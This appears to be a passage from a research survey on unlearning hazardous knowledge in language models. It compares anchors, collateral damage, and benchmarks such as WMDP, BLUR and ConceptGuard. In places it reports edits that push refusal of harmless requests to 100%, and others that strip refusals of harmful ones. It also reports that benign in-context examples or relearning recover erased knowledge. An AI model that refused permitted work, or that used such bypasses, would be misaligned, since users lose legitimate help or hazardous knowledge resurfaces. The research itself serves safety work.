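In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) varied the anchor on the WMDP subjects to test the effect of replacing RMU's random direction with one that represents something in the model. The lead author also proposed Adaptive RMU.

To find such a direction, they collected two sets of prompts that differ in one respect, such as positive and negative film reviews, and trained a simple classifier to tell the sets apart by their hidden activations. The classifier's weights, rescaled to length 1, give a concept vector $v$. The edit then trains the model so that an activation $h$ on hazardous text becomes

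$$h + c\,v \quad\text{(addition)} \qquad\text{or}\qquad h - c\,(h\cdot v)\,v \quad\text{(ablation)}$$

Addition pushes the activation toward the concept, while ablation with $c = 1$ removes the activation's component along $v$. Wikitext is again the retain set.

Before any edit, Zephyr-7B scored 54.4% on WMDP (averaged over biology and cybersecurity) and 58.4% on MMLU. The table shows how addition changed the model. The last three columns show how often the behaviour occurred, in percent, in the original model, the model edited with a random vector, and the model edited with the concept vector.

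| Concept vector | WMDP | MMLU | Side behaviour | Original | Random vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 28.2 | 54.9 | Picks the true answer to a question that invites a common error | 39.0 | 38.4 | 44.9 |
| Positive sentiment | 26.5 | 54.8 | Labels a negative review as positive | 13.3 | 16.8 | 44.9 |
| Refusal | 26.7 | 51.7 | Refuses a harmless request | 8.6 | 9.6 | 37.5 |
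| Country to capital | 27.4 | 54.8 | Names the capital when given only a country | 24.6 | 11.2 | 69.0 |
| Present to past tense | 26.7 | 54.4 | Gives the past tense when given only a verb | 1.8 | 1.6 | 27.2 |

The anchor made almost no difference to the WMDP score. Zephyr-7B scored between 24.6% and 28.2% across ten concept vectors, and between 25.1% and 26.5% with random vectors. MMLU averaged 53.6% with the concept vectors and 55.0% with the random ones, a small gap given that the random runs differed from each other by nearly four points. But the side behaviours depended heavily on the vector. Editing Llama 3 8B Instruct with the refusal vector raised its refusal rate on the test's harmless requests from 3.8% to 100%.

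These behaviours appeared on film reviews, country names and everyday instructions. The edit was meant only to change activations on hazardous text and preserve them on Wikipedia text, so it spread to prompts that resemble neither. One likely reason is that Wikipedia contains no instructions to an assistant, so the retain loss does little to constrain how the model responds to them. An edit that uses a random vector may spread just as far without producing a recognisable behaviour. It halved the model's score on capital cities.

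Ablating the refusal direction from activations on hazardous text lowered Llama 3's WMDP score from 58.7% to 38.4%, but it also cut the model's refusals of harmful requests from 98.1% to 1.9%. Someone who looked only at WMDP would think this dangerous edit had partly succeeded as a safety measure.

Dang and colleagues also discuss two kinds of anchor meant to produce more sensible replies. Shen and colleagues (2025) redirect hazardous text toward the state a model is in when asked about things that don't exist, so that it still writes coherently but can't answer. ReVa (2026), a variant of RMU, uses a refusal vector to make the edited model more honest. Given what the refusal vector did to Llama 3, anyone using such an anchor should check how often the edited model refuses harmless requests.

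A random anchor has to stay the same throughout the edit. When Dang and colleagues drew a new random vector at every step, Zephyr-7B's WMDP score fell only to 53.1%, compared with 26.5% for a fixed vector. The algebra shows why. Suppose $h_0$ is the original activation and $u$ a random vector of length 1 that is equally likely to point in any direction, so that it averages to zero. The expected loss is then

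$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - (h_0 + c\,u)\rVert^2 = \lVert h - h_0\rVert^2 + c^2$$

which is smallest when $h = h_0$, meaning that the model doesn't change at all. In the experiment, activations on hazardous text kept a cosine of 0.98 with the original ones, compared with 0.11 for the fixed vector.

Adding the concept vectors while the model runs, without training, changed its behaviour but did not selectively erase hazardous knowledge. WMDP and MMLU scores either stayed the same or fell together. Training confines most of the loss to the hazardous subjects. Even so, Dang and colleagues acknowledge that their edits may be "superficial masking", which blocks access to the knowledge but leaves it in the weights.

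### From spaniels to virology

Some of the findings on images probably hold for text too. A synonym should be a poor anchor in any model, because it leads to the same knowledge. RA² supports the idea that a nearby anchor protects related knowledge better than a distant one, although the evidence is strong for only one of its two models.

The effect on erasure is less consistent. The choice of anchor determined whether "dog" was removed from an image generator or left nearly intact, but it hardly affected Zephyr-7B's WMDP score. An edit passes the image test only if the model draws something else, whereas almost any large disturbance can stop a model from picking the right letter out of four. The effect also depends on the model and the training method. In Qwen2.5-7B, a random vector lowered the WMDP score only from 64.4% to 58.8%, while two vectors that represent ways of prompting the model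 to reason lowered it to about 42% but also lowered MMLU by 9 to 13 points. The ELM training method erased little biology knowledge when random probabilities replaced the novice's.

The best anchors for images may also be unsafe for hazardous knowledge. Producing a Clumber spaniel when asked for an English springer is harmless, but the closest relative of a dangerous procedure may well be another dangerous procedure, and a model redirected there would still be useful to an attacker. An editor would need an anchor that is close to the erased concept in every respect except the danger. A sibling exclusive concept comes nearest to this, but the idea is easier to apply to dog breeds than to a research field with no single name and no obvious sibling. RA² avoids the problem by finding anchors among Wikipedia activations one token at a time, so nobody chooses or inspects them.

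None of these studies compares a synonym, a close relative, a general field and an unrelated topic as anchors for the same biological or cybersecurity knowledge. Dang and colleagues come closest with their concept vectors, since they held the method fixed and changed only the direction. But truthfulness, sentiment and the names of capital cities are all unrelated to virology and software exploits. They would all count as unrelated anchors in the image experiments, and Bui and colleagues found that such anchors behave much alike. This may be why the concept vectors all produced nearly the same WMDP score.

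## How related concepts are damaged, and how they reveal what was erased

Removing a dangerous subject from a model also changes how it handles harmless text on related subjects. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) give the example of someone asking whether Botox is an appropriate treatment for migraines. Botox is a medicine, but its active ingredient, botulinum toxin, is also a potential biological weapon, so it isn't obvious whether an edited model should still know the answer. Keeping the answer is also risky, because the model may be able to work out erased facts from the related harmless ones it still knows.

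### Shared words, activations and weights

Defensive and offensive work in the same field share a vocabulary. A report on patching a software flaw and a guide to exploiting it name the same functions and describe the same bug. Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, argues that a model's early and middle layers therefore compute similar hidden activations for both texts. The activations differ mainly in the deeper layers, which combine the whole sentence and so reflect the purpose of the request. The two kinds of text also share weights, since a model stores far more concepts than it has neurons and each neuron helps represent many of them.

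A short calculation shows how damage spreads through shared weights. Take one weight matrix $W$ and one token of erased text. Let $h_e$ be the activation that enters $W$, and let $g_e$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the output of $W$. One step of gradient ascent with step size $\eta$ adds this to the matrix:

$$\Delta W = \eta\, g_e h_e^\top$$

A harmless token with activation $h_n$ and gradient $g_n$ passes through the same matrix, so its loss changes by about

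$$\Delta L_n \approx g_n^\top\, \Delta W\, h_n = \eta\,(g_n \cdot g_e)(h_n \cdot h_e)$$

The factor $h_n \cdot h_e$ measures how much the two activations overlap, and $g_n \cdot g_e$ measures whether the same change in output hurts both predictions. The harmless token's loss doesn't change if the activations are at right angles, but it rises almost as much as the erased token's if both pairs of vectors nearly coincide. RMU and ELM use other losses, but they also change matrices that harmless text passes through, so overlapping activations cause similar damage.

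### Losses on neighbouring subjects

RMU's large losses on computer security and virology are consistent with this pattern, as are the lower scores that Gandikota and colleagues report for ELM on subjects close to the erased one. ELM's overall loss of 1.9 MMLU points on Zephyr-7B is about what we would see if accuracy fell to chance on three subjects and stayed the same on the other 54, but small losses across many subjects could also explain it.

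On some models, the damage extends well beyond neighbouring subjects. When Gandikota and colleagues applied RMU to the base version of Llama 3 8B, MMLU fell from 62.1% to 40.1%, compared with 57.2% after ELM. RMU also left accuracy on the WMDP biology questions at 49.4%, so it did more harm than ELM and erased less. Poor settings may partly explain this, since RMU's scale must be tuned again for each model. ELM also damaged a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, lowering its MMLU score from 80.8% to 78.4%, a loss similar to Zephyr-7B's, as its biology score fell from 82.7% to 33.1%.

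### What a retain set can protect

The retain set is the editor's main defence against these losses. Training on a harmless text restores what the edit has just damaged there. But the formula above is symmetric, so a step of ordinary training on the harmless token lowers the loss on the erased token by the same amount, $\eta\,(g_n \cdot g_e)(h_n \cdot h_e)$. A retain text close enough to protect vulnerable knowledge can therefore also teach the model some of what the edit removed.

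This would explain why Li and colleagues got better results from Wikitext than from harmless text in the same field. General text interferes little with the erasure, but for the same reason it does little to protect the neighbouring field. Ronchetti argues that earlier methods that protect the activations of general web text preserve trivia and everyday coding but leave the harmless side of a dangerous field unprotected. His argument is plausible, but he doesn't test it by running his own method with general text.

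In *What Should LLMs Forget*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) erased facts about public figures from language models. They compared each retained item's answers before and after the edit using ROUGE-L, which measures how much of one text's wording appears in another in the same order. Answers deteriorated most for items whose activations were closest to those of the forget set, as expected from the calculation above.

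They then designed a sampling rule that shows the model these vulnerable items more often. It ranks all retained items by their distance from the forget set:

$$d(x) = \sqrt{(h_x - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h_x - \mu)}$$

Here $h_x$ is the item's activation, $\mu$ is the average activation of the forget set, and $\Sigma$ describes how widely the forget set spreads in each direction. Dividing by the spread means that a difference counts for less along a direction in which the forget set itself varies a lot. The closest item has rank 1, and each item gets the sampling weight

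$$w(x) = 1 + \beta \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\text{rank}(x)}{\lceil \alpha N \rceil}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of retained items, $\alpha$ the share that receives extra weight, and $\beta$ the size of the bonus. With 1,000 items, $\alpha = 10\%$ and $\beta = 3$, which is one of the settings Xu and colleagues used, the closest item gets a weight of 3.97 and the fiftieth gets 2.5. From the hundredth onward, every item has a weight of 1. The closest hundred then make up about 22% of the retain items the model sees, instead of 10%. The ranking needs only one pass over the data before training starts, because it barely changes during the edit.

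Adding this rule to an edit of Llama 3 8B Instruct raised the score on neighbouring facts from 61.6 to 67.7 with one training algorithm and from 65.3 to 71.1 with another. The unedited model scored 87.6, so most of the damage remained. The damage barely showed on MMLU, where the model scored 63.3% before the edit and 63.5% and 63.0% after it.

The rule also had a mixed effect on forgetting. On direct questions about the erased facts, overlap with the correct answers fell from 17.7 to 13.5 and from 14.0 to 11.2. When Xu and colleagues used adversarial prompts, overlap rose from 26.8 to 32.5 and from 31.5 to 34.0. The extra training on the neighbours seems to have made the erased facts a little easier to extract with adversarial prompts, though it isn't clear why overlap fell on direct questions.

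### Questions that mix harmful and harmless content

The usual tests put hazardous and harmless questions in separate sets, but real requests often mix the two. Hu and colleagues built a benchmark called BLUR to test models on such mixtures. For the WMDP part, they rewrote multiple-choice questions on biology and chemistry as open questions. They then added to each a random question from a set of 713 on seven college subjects, such as astronomy and sociology. The edited model should still be able to answer the college question.

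The table shows results for edits of Zephyr-7B. Overlap is the share of the unedited model's answer to the college question that reappears, in order, in the edited model's answer. Perplexity is calculated using the unedited model, and lower is better.

| Edit | Overlap, college question alone | Overlap, both questions | Perplexity, college question alone | Perplexity, both questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
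| None | 1 (by definition) | not given | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.23 | 0.06 | 107.9 | 573.7 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain penalty | 0.29 | 0.08 | 69.0 | 140.7 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 0.19 | 0.06 | 101.0 | 273.9 |
| SCRUB | 0.33 | 0.10 | 2.4 | 6.0 |

Overlap falls by more than two-thirds for every edit. Part of this fall is probably unrelated to unlearning, because a model that answers two questions has less room for each. In a printed example, the unedited model's answer on Euler's theorem breaks off mid-sentence. The comparison omits the unedited model's overlap on the double questions, so it can't show how large this effect is. Perplexity is more informative because it includes that baseline. Adding the hazardous question multiplied the unedited model's perplexity by 1.5 and the edited models' by between 2 and 5. But every edit except SCRUB had already ruined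 the model's answers to college questions even without the hazardous question, so their results are weak evidence of how a careful edit would perform.

In BLUR's other test, Hu and colleagues replaced one wrong option in harmless MMLU questions with a term that is common in the WMDP forget set. In one example, option C of an abstract algebra question became the abbreviation of a viral enzyme. The right answer is still there, and the new option should be easy to reject.

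After this change, RMU's accuracy fell from 61.0% to 49.7%, losing nearly a third of its advantage over guessing. The scores for gradient ascent, SCRUB and two versions of negative preference optimisation changed by less than two points, and three of the four rose. Hu and colleagues suggest that these methods make the erased terms so improbable that the model rejects the new option even more easily. RMU instead disturbs the activation at the hazardous word, which the model uses when processing the rest of the question. This matches what Ling and colleagues saw when they put a whole WMDP question before a harmless one.

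So a single word from the erased field can spoil an RMU model's answer about algebra. Models trained with the gradient methods avoided this fault, but they answered the open questions in the table above far worse than their MMLU scores of 57% to 60% would suggest.

### Two uses of one concept

In BLUR, the harmless and hazardous questions are unrelated. *ConceptGuard* (Kale and Harris, 2026) tests the harder case in which both concern the same concept. Its benchmark has 2,583 pairs of a harmful and a benign request, covering 68 concepts. Cybersecurity has the most pairs, with 302, followed by social engineering (tricking people into giving up access or information), with 219.

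The benchmark's harmful requests and answers come from an existing dataset. GPT-5 wrote a benign counterpart to each, and two annotators supervised the work. The benchmark leaves out concepts with no innocent use, such as bioterrorism, so it covers fraud and disinformation better than the catastrophic risks WMDP was written for.

The test starts by making the model worse. Kale and Harris train it on both halves of the data, then apply an unlearning method to the harmful half, using the benign half as the retain set. A language model grades how harmful the answers to harmful requests are and how helpful the answers to benign requests are, and the difference is the separation:

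$$\text{separation} = \text{average helpfulness} - \text{average harmfulness}$$

A perfect model would score 1. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, where SimNPO is a variant of negative preference optimisation and UNDIAL trains the model on its own predictions with the harmful tokens turned down:

| Version | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
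| Trained on both halves | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
| Then gradient ascent | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Then SimNPO | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| Then UNDIAL | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Then RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Trained on the benign half and refusals | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Trained on the benign half only | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Gradient ascent removed the harmful answers and most of the helpful ones. RMU did best of the four methods, but it reached only half the separation of a model that had never trained on the harmful half. That model reasonably approximates what unlearning aims for, and it shows that the harmful and helpful uses can be separated. Refusal training also achieved more separation than every unlearning method, though separation measures only behaviour.

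The gap is notable because the conditions were easy. The retain set included a benign partner on the same concept for each harmful item, and the editors trained on all of them. GPT-3.5 wrote the harmful answers and GPT-5 the benign ones, so a model could partly tell them apart by style. The model had also learned the harmful material only recently, whereas it picks up real hazardous knowledge throughout its original training.

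Kale and Harris also ranked the concepts by separation and found that the order hardly depended on the method. In a small Qwen model, anonymity and social media were among the three best concepts for all four methods, and robotics and surveillance were among the three worst. In Llama, encryption, social engineering and telecommunications ranked highest for every method. The order did change between models, and automation was one of the best concepts for three methods on Qwen but one of the worst for all four on Llama.

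They conclude that separation depends more on the concept and the model than on the method. This is true of which concepts separate well, but the method still strongly affects the overall level of separation. On the largest Qwen model, with 32 billion parameters, separation was 0.01 after gradient ascent and 0.53 after RMU. A better method can help a good deal, but an editor shouldn't expect it to fix the concepts that every method handles badly. The editor also can't tell from results on one model which concepts those will be on another.

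### Forbidding changes along benign directions

A retain loss discourages damage to a model's handling of harmless text but doesn't prevent it. Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning, which Ronchetti proposes in a single-author preprint, is designed so that some of this damage cannot occur. ROCR protects ordinary text in a similar way, but its protected activations come from Wikipedia, while Ronchetti's come from benign queries in ConceptGuard that are matched to harmful ones.

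The method has four steps at each layer it edits:

1. Run the benign queries through the model and record the activation $h$ that enters the layer's weight matrix at every token.
2. Average $hh^\top$ over all tokens. The leading eigenvectors of this average are the directions that benign activations use most.
3. Keep the smallest number $r$ of eigenvectors that together account for 95% of the activations' squared length, and put them in a matrix $V_r$.
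4. Multiply every proposed change to the weights by the projection $P_\perp = I - V_r V_r^\top$.

If a benign activation lies entirely within the protected directions, it equals $V_r c$ for some list of numbers $c$, and

$$P_\perp V_r c = V_r c - V_r (V_r^\top V_r)\, c = 0$$

because the eigenvectors are at right angles to each other and have length 1. The change $\Delta W P_\perp$ then has no effect on it. In terms of the earlier formula, the projection removes the part of $h_e$ that overlaps with benign activations, so the product that carries the damage disappears. The guarantee covers the matched queries only up to the 5% of squared length left out, and it doesn't cover harmless text that uses other directions.

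Ronchetti tries the projection in two forms. One trains a low-rank adapter by gradient ascent on cybersecurity text, with a cap that stops the loss from growing without limit. The other edits the weights directly, with no training:

$$W' = W - W P_f P_\perp$$

$P_f$ projects onto the main directions of the hazardous text. Without $P_\perp$, the edit would delete the layer's response to those directions altogether.

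How much of the response the edit can delete depends on the overlap. Suppose that the hazardous text has a single direction $f$ and the benign text a single direction $b$, both of length 1, with an angle $\varphi$ between them. Working through the formula gives

$$W' f = (1 - \sin^2\varphi)\, W f = \cos^2\varphi\; W f$$

The edit removes the whole response when the two directions are at a right angle (a cosine of 0), 75% of it at a cosine of 0.5, and only 19% at a cosine of 0.9. The edit can therefore do least about the concepts that most need protection.

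Ronchetti argues that there is plenty of room left, because the protected directions take up on average only 8% of the dimensions in the layers he edits. But the usable room depends on how much of the hazardous activations lies in the remaining 92%, and that may be very little if the two kinds of text are as similar as he says.

His tests of both forms on small open-weight models suggest as much. The results below are in percent. The last two columns show the percentage of held-out ConceptGuard queries that the model answered rather than refused, with the harmful shares derived from his separation scores.

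| Model | Edit | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | Harmful queries answered | Benign queries answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | None | 41.1 | 57.1 | 30.6 | 100 |
| | Adapter | 40.6 | 56.3 | 23.3 | 100 |
| | Direct | 39.1 | 54.6 | 40.9 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | None | 49.3 | 73.9 | 22.5 | 100 |
| | Adapter | 48.0 | 72.9 | 3.9 | 100 |
| | Direct | 48.2 | 73.2 | 22.2 | 100 |
| Granite 4.2 3B | None | 38.4 | 52.4 | 78.0 | 99.6 |
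| | Adapter | 28.1 | 32.3 | 66.9 | 99.8 |
| | Direct | 31.5 | 41.1 | 73.2 | 99.6 |

On Gemma, the direct edit lowered WMDP accuracy by two points and MMLU accuracy by two and a half. It also made the model answer harmful queries more often. The last column counts answers whether or not they are correct, though Ronchetti describes it as accuracy and reports that it stayed at 99.6% or higher. Granite's figure stayed in that range even though the adapter lowered its MMLU accuracy by 20 points, so the measure can't show whether a model has kept its benign knowledge.

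The adapter's best result is on Qwen, which began to refuse nearly all harmful queries although nobody had trained it to refuse. Its WMDP score hardly moved, so the knowledge seems intact. Ronchetti suggests that the edit made technical answers less likely, so the model fell back on its existing refusals. A fourth model, SmolLM3, fits this account because it almost never refused before the edit and didn't start afterwards. Only Granite's WMDP score fell a lot, and its general knowledge fell too.

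The results of Ronchetti's relearning test are weaker than they look. He trained the edited Qwen for 100 steps on cybersecurity text that the edit had not used. After an adapter edit without the projection, the model regained half of its lost WMDP accuracy within 30 steps. Neither edit with the projection showed any recovery, but those two had lowered the score by only about one point, or roughly 20 of 1,987 questions, so the model had almost nothing to relearn. Ronchetti acknowledges the narrow margin, and he doesn't compare his method with RMU.

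### Neighbours that give the erased fact away

All this work assumes that models should keep harmless related knowledge. *UIPE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the concern that such knowledge can be used to reconstruct what was erased. For example, suppose a model has unlearned that a patient called John has diabetes. If it retains that John needs regular insulin and that insulin treats diabetes, it can still infer the diagnosis.

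To test this, they invented 12 people with 10 attributes each and wrote two question-and-answer pairs for every attribute. One pair states the fact to be erased, and the other states a related fact that implies it. They taught Llama 2 7B both sets, then used gradient ascent on only the facts to be erased. The model forgot these facts less thoroughly than a model that had never learned the related ones. Unlearning both sets together improved forgetting considerably, with about the same general ability.

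The result is consistent with the model deriving erased facts from related ones, but there are simpler explanations. Learning the related facts may have strengthened the erased ones in the weights, since the two sets are so similar. Unlearning both sets also applies gradient ascent to twice as much text. A better test would check whether the edited model answers a question correctly more often when it retains the related fact that implies the answer.

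An editor rarely has a list of all the related facts, so Wang and colleagues looked for a way to remove them without one. They measure how closely two facts are related by comparing their gradients. If the erased fact is the answer $y$ to a question $x$, and the related fact is the answer $y'$ to $x'$, the measure is

$$R = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta P(y \mid x),\; \nabla_\theta P(y' \mid x')\big)$$

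where $\theta$ stands for all the weights and $P$ for the probability the model gives to the answer. A value near 1 means that the same change in the weights would weaken both answers, and a value near 0 means that weakening one leaves the other alone. This is the overlap from the start of the section, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. It therefore predicts collateral damage just as it predicts the removal of clues.

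In their experiment, unlearning the erased facts did weaken the related ones too, but this effect stopped after about eight passes through the data. Their method, UIPE, pushes further in the direction the edit has already taken. If $v$ is the total change that unlearning made to the weights, the new weights are

$$\theta_{\text{UIPE}} = \theta_{\text{original}} + (1 + \alpha)\, v$$

The part of $v$ that weakens a related fact has length $\lVert v\rVert R$ when $v$ points along the erased fact's gradient. With $\lVert v\rVert = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, this length grows from 0.8 to 1.2 for a closely related fact with $R = 0.8$, but only from 0.10 to 0.15 for a distant fact with $R = 0.1$. Closely related facts therefore receive most of the extra change. The method needs no further data or training.

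Wang and colleagues tested UIPE on TOFU, a benchmark of 200 fictional authors, by adding it to gradient ascent and three related methods. When 1% of the data had to be forgotten, UIPE brought one of these methods close to perfect forgetting with little loss of general ability. At 5% and 10%, it did not improve on the best forgetting that negative preference optimisation had achieved alone, but it preserved more of the model's ability. At 10%, it gave the other three methods little or no help. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the poor quality of $v$ when the forget set is large, since extending a poor edit does not improve it. This is discouraging for hazardous knowledge, where the forget set represents a whole field.

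Training an edited model on related text can also bring back erased knowledge. Hu and colleagues took models edited on WMDP and trained them on three kinds of harmless text that did not contain the answers to the test questions. After a model was edited with gradient ascent, its answers to hazardous questions had an overlap of 0.12 with the original answers. Training on loosely related text raised this to 0.31, compared with 0.17 for general college biology and 0.15 for meaningless filler text. The small gain from filler is probably a return of fluency, because these models had been writing near-gibberish. The much larger gain from related text suggests that this training also restored some of the knowledge.

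Even one benign example in the prompt can help an attacker. Ronchetti placed a matched harmless question and answer before each harmful query to Qwen. This raised the share of harmful queries answered from 17.9% to 37.4% in the unedited model, and from 1.5% to 15.8% after the adapter edit. Two or four examples had a weaker effect. Because this edit mainly strengthened refusals, the test measures how context bypasses refusals more than whether the model can infer knowledge it has lost.

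Anyone removing hazardous knowledge from a model therefore has to choose how much related knowledge to lose. Using a retain set or a projection to protect related concepts more strongly limits how much the edit can change where erased and harmless text overlap, so the model keeps more clues to what was erased. Removing the related concepts too makes the erasure more thorough, but takes away knowledge that researchers and students need. Gradient similarity can show which facts lie close to the erased one, but it cannot distinguish clues worth removing from harmless facts worth keeping. An expert in the field has to make that distinction, and in virology or software security many facts fit both descriptions.

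## Why knowledge in text does not sit on single tokens

To spare related knowledge, an editor would ideally change only how the model responds to the words that carry the erased concept. This nearly works in image generators, because a concept usually enters through its name in the prompt. Kumari and colleagues erased Grumpy Cat by changing what the model draws for those two words. Even in image generators, though, some paraphrased prompts still brought back memorised pictures. The problem is much larger in text, where a description can bring up a concept as well as its name can.

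### A boy with a scar

The sentence "The boy with the lightning-shaped scar pushed his trolley toward platform nine and three-quarters" contains no token that names Harry Potter, his school or his friends. Anyone who knows the books still recognises him, and so can a language model trained on them.

A filter that looks for "Harry Potter" would not catch this sentence in a prompt, or a reply such as "he is on his way to a school for young wizards". If the training loss counted only the words "Harry" and "Potter", the model might stop calling the boy Harry, but the training would not weaken the link from the scar to his dead parents, or from the platform to the school. It could also make the model worse at naming Prince Harry.

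Removing the single most telling word doesn't help either. Take a vaguer description: a boy, an orphan, with glasses, a scar on his forehead and a pet owl. Suppose that fiction contains 100,000 other characters, of whom one in 3 is a boy, one in 20 is an orphan, one in 10 wears glasses, one in 500 has such a scar and one in 200 keeps an owl. (These numbers are invented.) If the traits are independent, the expected number of other characters who fit the whole description is

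$$\frac{100{,}000}{3 \times 20 \times 10 \times 500 \times 200} \approx 0.002$$

Without the owl the number rises to 0.33, and without the scar it rises to 0.83, so Harry Potter is still a good guess in both cases. It jumps to about 167 only when both clues are missing. The combination of clues identifies him, and no single clue is necessary.

A person asking a technical question can also avoid the term on an editor's list. They can describe a microbe by its family, its hosts and the disease it causes, or a software flaw by the kind of mistake behind it.

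### Where a model looks up a named fact

There is nevertheless good evidence that particular tokens matter for recall. Meng and colleagues (2022) introduced causal tracing, which looks for the activations that carry a fact through the model:

1. Run the model on a prompt about a named subject, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", and record every hidden activation.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the subject's tokens, so that the model no longer gives the right answer.
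3. Repeat the noisy run many times, each time restoring one recorded activation, and see how far the right answer recovers.

The effect of an activation $h$ is the difference between the last two runs:

$$\text{effect}(h) = p(\text{answer} \mid \text{noise, } h \text{ restored}) - p(\text{answer} \mid \text{noise})$$

If noise cut the probability of "Paris" from 0.9 to 0.1 and restoring one activation brought it back to 0.6, that activation would have an effect of 0.5. Meng and colleagues found large effects in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name, and concluded that the MLPs there recall the fact. Rank-one Concept Redirection, which edits the vector at the last token of a person's name, builds on this work.

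Causal tracing adds noise to the subject's name, so it only shows how a model recalls a fact when the text names the subject. The sentence about the scar doesn't include the name. The model would have to combine the clues at some later point in the sentence, and an edit made at the name might not affect that step.

Hase and colleagues (2023) raised a different objection. They found that the layers causal tracing identifies do not predict the layers at which edits succeed. Tracing finds a place that information passes through, whereas an edit only needs a place from which it can change the answer, and a model has many of those. For example, Dang and colleagues found that RMU works in the early layers of Zephyr-7B because activations there are small in norm compared with the anchor vector, a reason unrelated to where the model stores its knowledge of virology.

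Editing named facts one at a time also scales badly to a whole concept. Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, tested MEMIT, a later method from Meng's group that changes many facts at once. MEMIT treats each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, so an editor who wants to erase uranium has to list every relation in which uranium appears. On Gemma 2 2B, it cut accuracy on erased concepts to 16% of the original level, but also cut accuracy on similar subjects to 38% and on MMLU to 57%.

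### Giving some tokens more weight

A less demanding idea is that some tokens in the forget set matter more than others. Plain gradient ascent penalises them all equally, including "the" and "of". Token weighting multiplies each token's term by a weight $\omega_i$, so that training minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \omega_i \log p(y_i \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}, x)$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ are the tokens to forget. ELM does something similar when it compares a novice's and an expert's probability for each token, but the methods below only decide where to push and supply no anchor.

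Koh, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, set the weights by entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

$$H_i = -\sum_{v} p_i(v)\log p_i(v), \qquad \omega_i = \frac{n\,H_i}{\sum_{j} H_j}$$

A function word like "the" usually has few plausible alternatives, so its entropy is low, while a name or an occupation has many. For four tokens with entropies of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 1.6, the weights are 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 and 3.2. The weights always add up to the number of tokens, so the total penalty stays at about the same scale.

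Several earlier rules use only the probability of the correct token, which is less informative. If that probability is 0.5, the entropy can range from 0.69, if one other token has all the remaining probability, to about 6.6, if the remainder is spread equally over all the other tokens in a vocabulary of 128,000.

Koh and colleagues tested the rule on answers from TOFU, the benchmark of fictional authors, in which other researchers had marked the words that carry the answer. They measured how often a rule gives a marked token a higher weight than an unmarked one, which would happen half the time by chance (a score of 0.5). The best rule based on the correct token's probability scored 0.66, and entropy scored at least 0.06 higher than every other rule. In "predominantly wrote in the genre of Love Inspired", only entropy singled out the last two words. Rules that select all nouns or names also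 selected the author's name, which the question had already given.

On the marked tokens, the edited models came close to the ideal, a model that had never seen the tenth of the authors chosen for removal. That model gave the tokens an average probability of 0.415, since many answers are partly guessable, while a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 that had learned about all the authors gave them 0.957. Entropy weighting brought the probability down to 0.415, and gradient ascent with equal weights brought it down to 0.578.

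The gain on WMDP was smaller. Koh and colleagues edited a 3-billion-parameter model, StableLM Zephyr, and chose a version from each method with an MMLU score near 35%:

| Weighting | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 53.0% | 35.8% | 45.0% |
| All tokens equal | 39.8% | 29.8% | 35.1% |
| Nouns only | 38.6% | 31.3% | 34.3% |
| Named entities only | 36.5% | 28.6% | 35.1% |
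| Entropy | 36.5% | 29.8% | 35.2% |

Weighting tokens by entropy removed three points more biology knowledge than weighting them equally, but no more cybersecurity knowledge. Selecting named entities with a standard parser worked as well or better. Every edit also removed about half of the model's advantage over guessing on MMLU, so none was precise enough to be useful.

Entropy also has an awkward blind spot. A model that knows a fact perfectly predicts it with confidence, so its entropy is low and the rule may treat it like a function word. Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Unlearning What Matters*, acknowledge this and use entropy only as a supplement. Their main signal comes from hiding the nouns in the question and measuring how much each token of the answer depended on them:

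$$\Delta_i = \big|\log p(y_i \mid \text{original text}) - \log p(y_i \mid \text{text with nouns hidden})\big|$$

They rescale both signals to run from 0 to 1 within each sample, and combine them as

$$\phi_i = 0.7\,\bar\Delta_i + 0.3\,\bar H_i$$

Here is an invented example for the answer "writes in English":

| Token | Probability | With nouns hidden | $\Delta_i$ | Entropy | Score $\phi_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
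| writes | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| in | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| English | 0.80 | 0.05 | 2.77 | 0.8 | 1 |

By default, the method then applies the forget loss only to the top-scoring 20% of tokens and ignores the rest. (A softer version gives every token some weight.) Wu and Zhou added the rule to four existing methods. On WMDP, where they hid the nouns in the forget-set passages themselves, the change from all tokens to the top 20% had these effects for two of the methods:

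| Model and method | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, unedited | 64.1% | 46.3% | 57.9% |
| Negative preference optimisation | 34.7 → 32.8 | 25.5 → 24.8 | 54.8 → 56.9 |
| RMU | 36.3 → 35.6 | 29.9 → 25.4 | 50.3 → 54.1 |
| Qwen3 8B, unedited | 75.9% | 54.3% | 66.3% |
| Negative preference optimisation | 42.6 → 40.8 | 28.0 → 25.4 | 57.1 → 61.6 |
| RMU | 42.4 → 42.0 | 30.2 → 26.2 | 57.5 → 62.3 |

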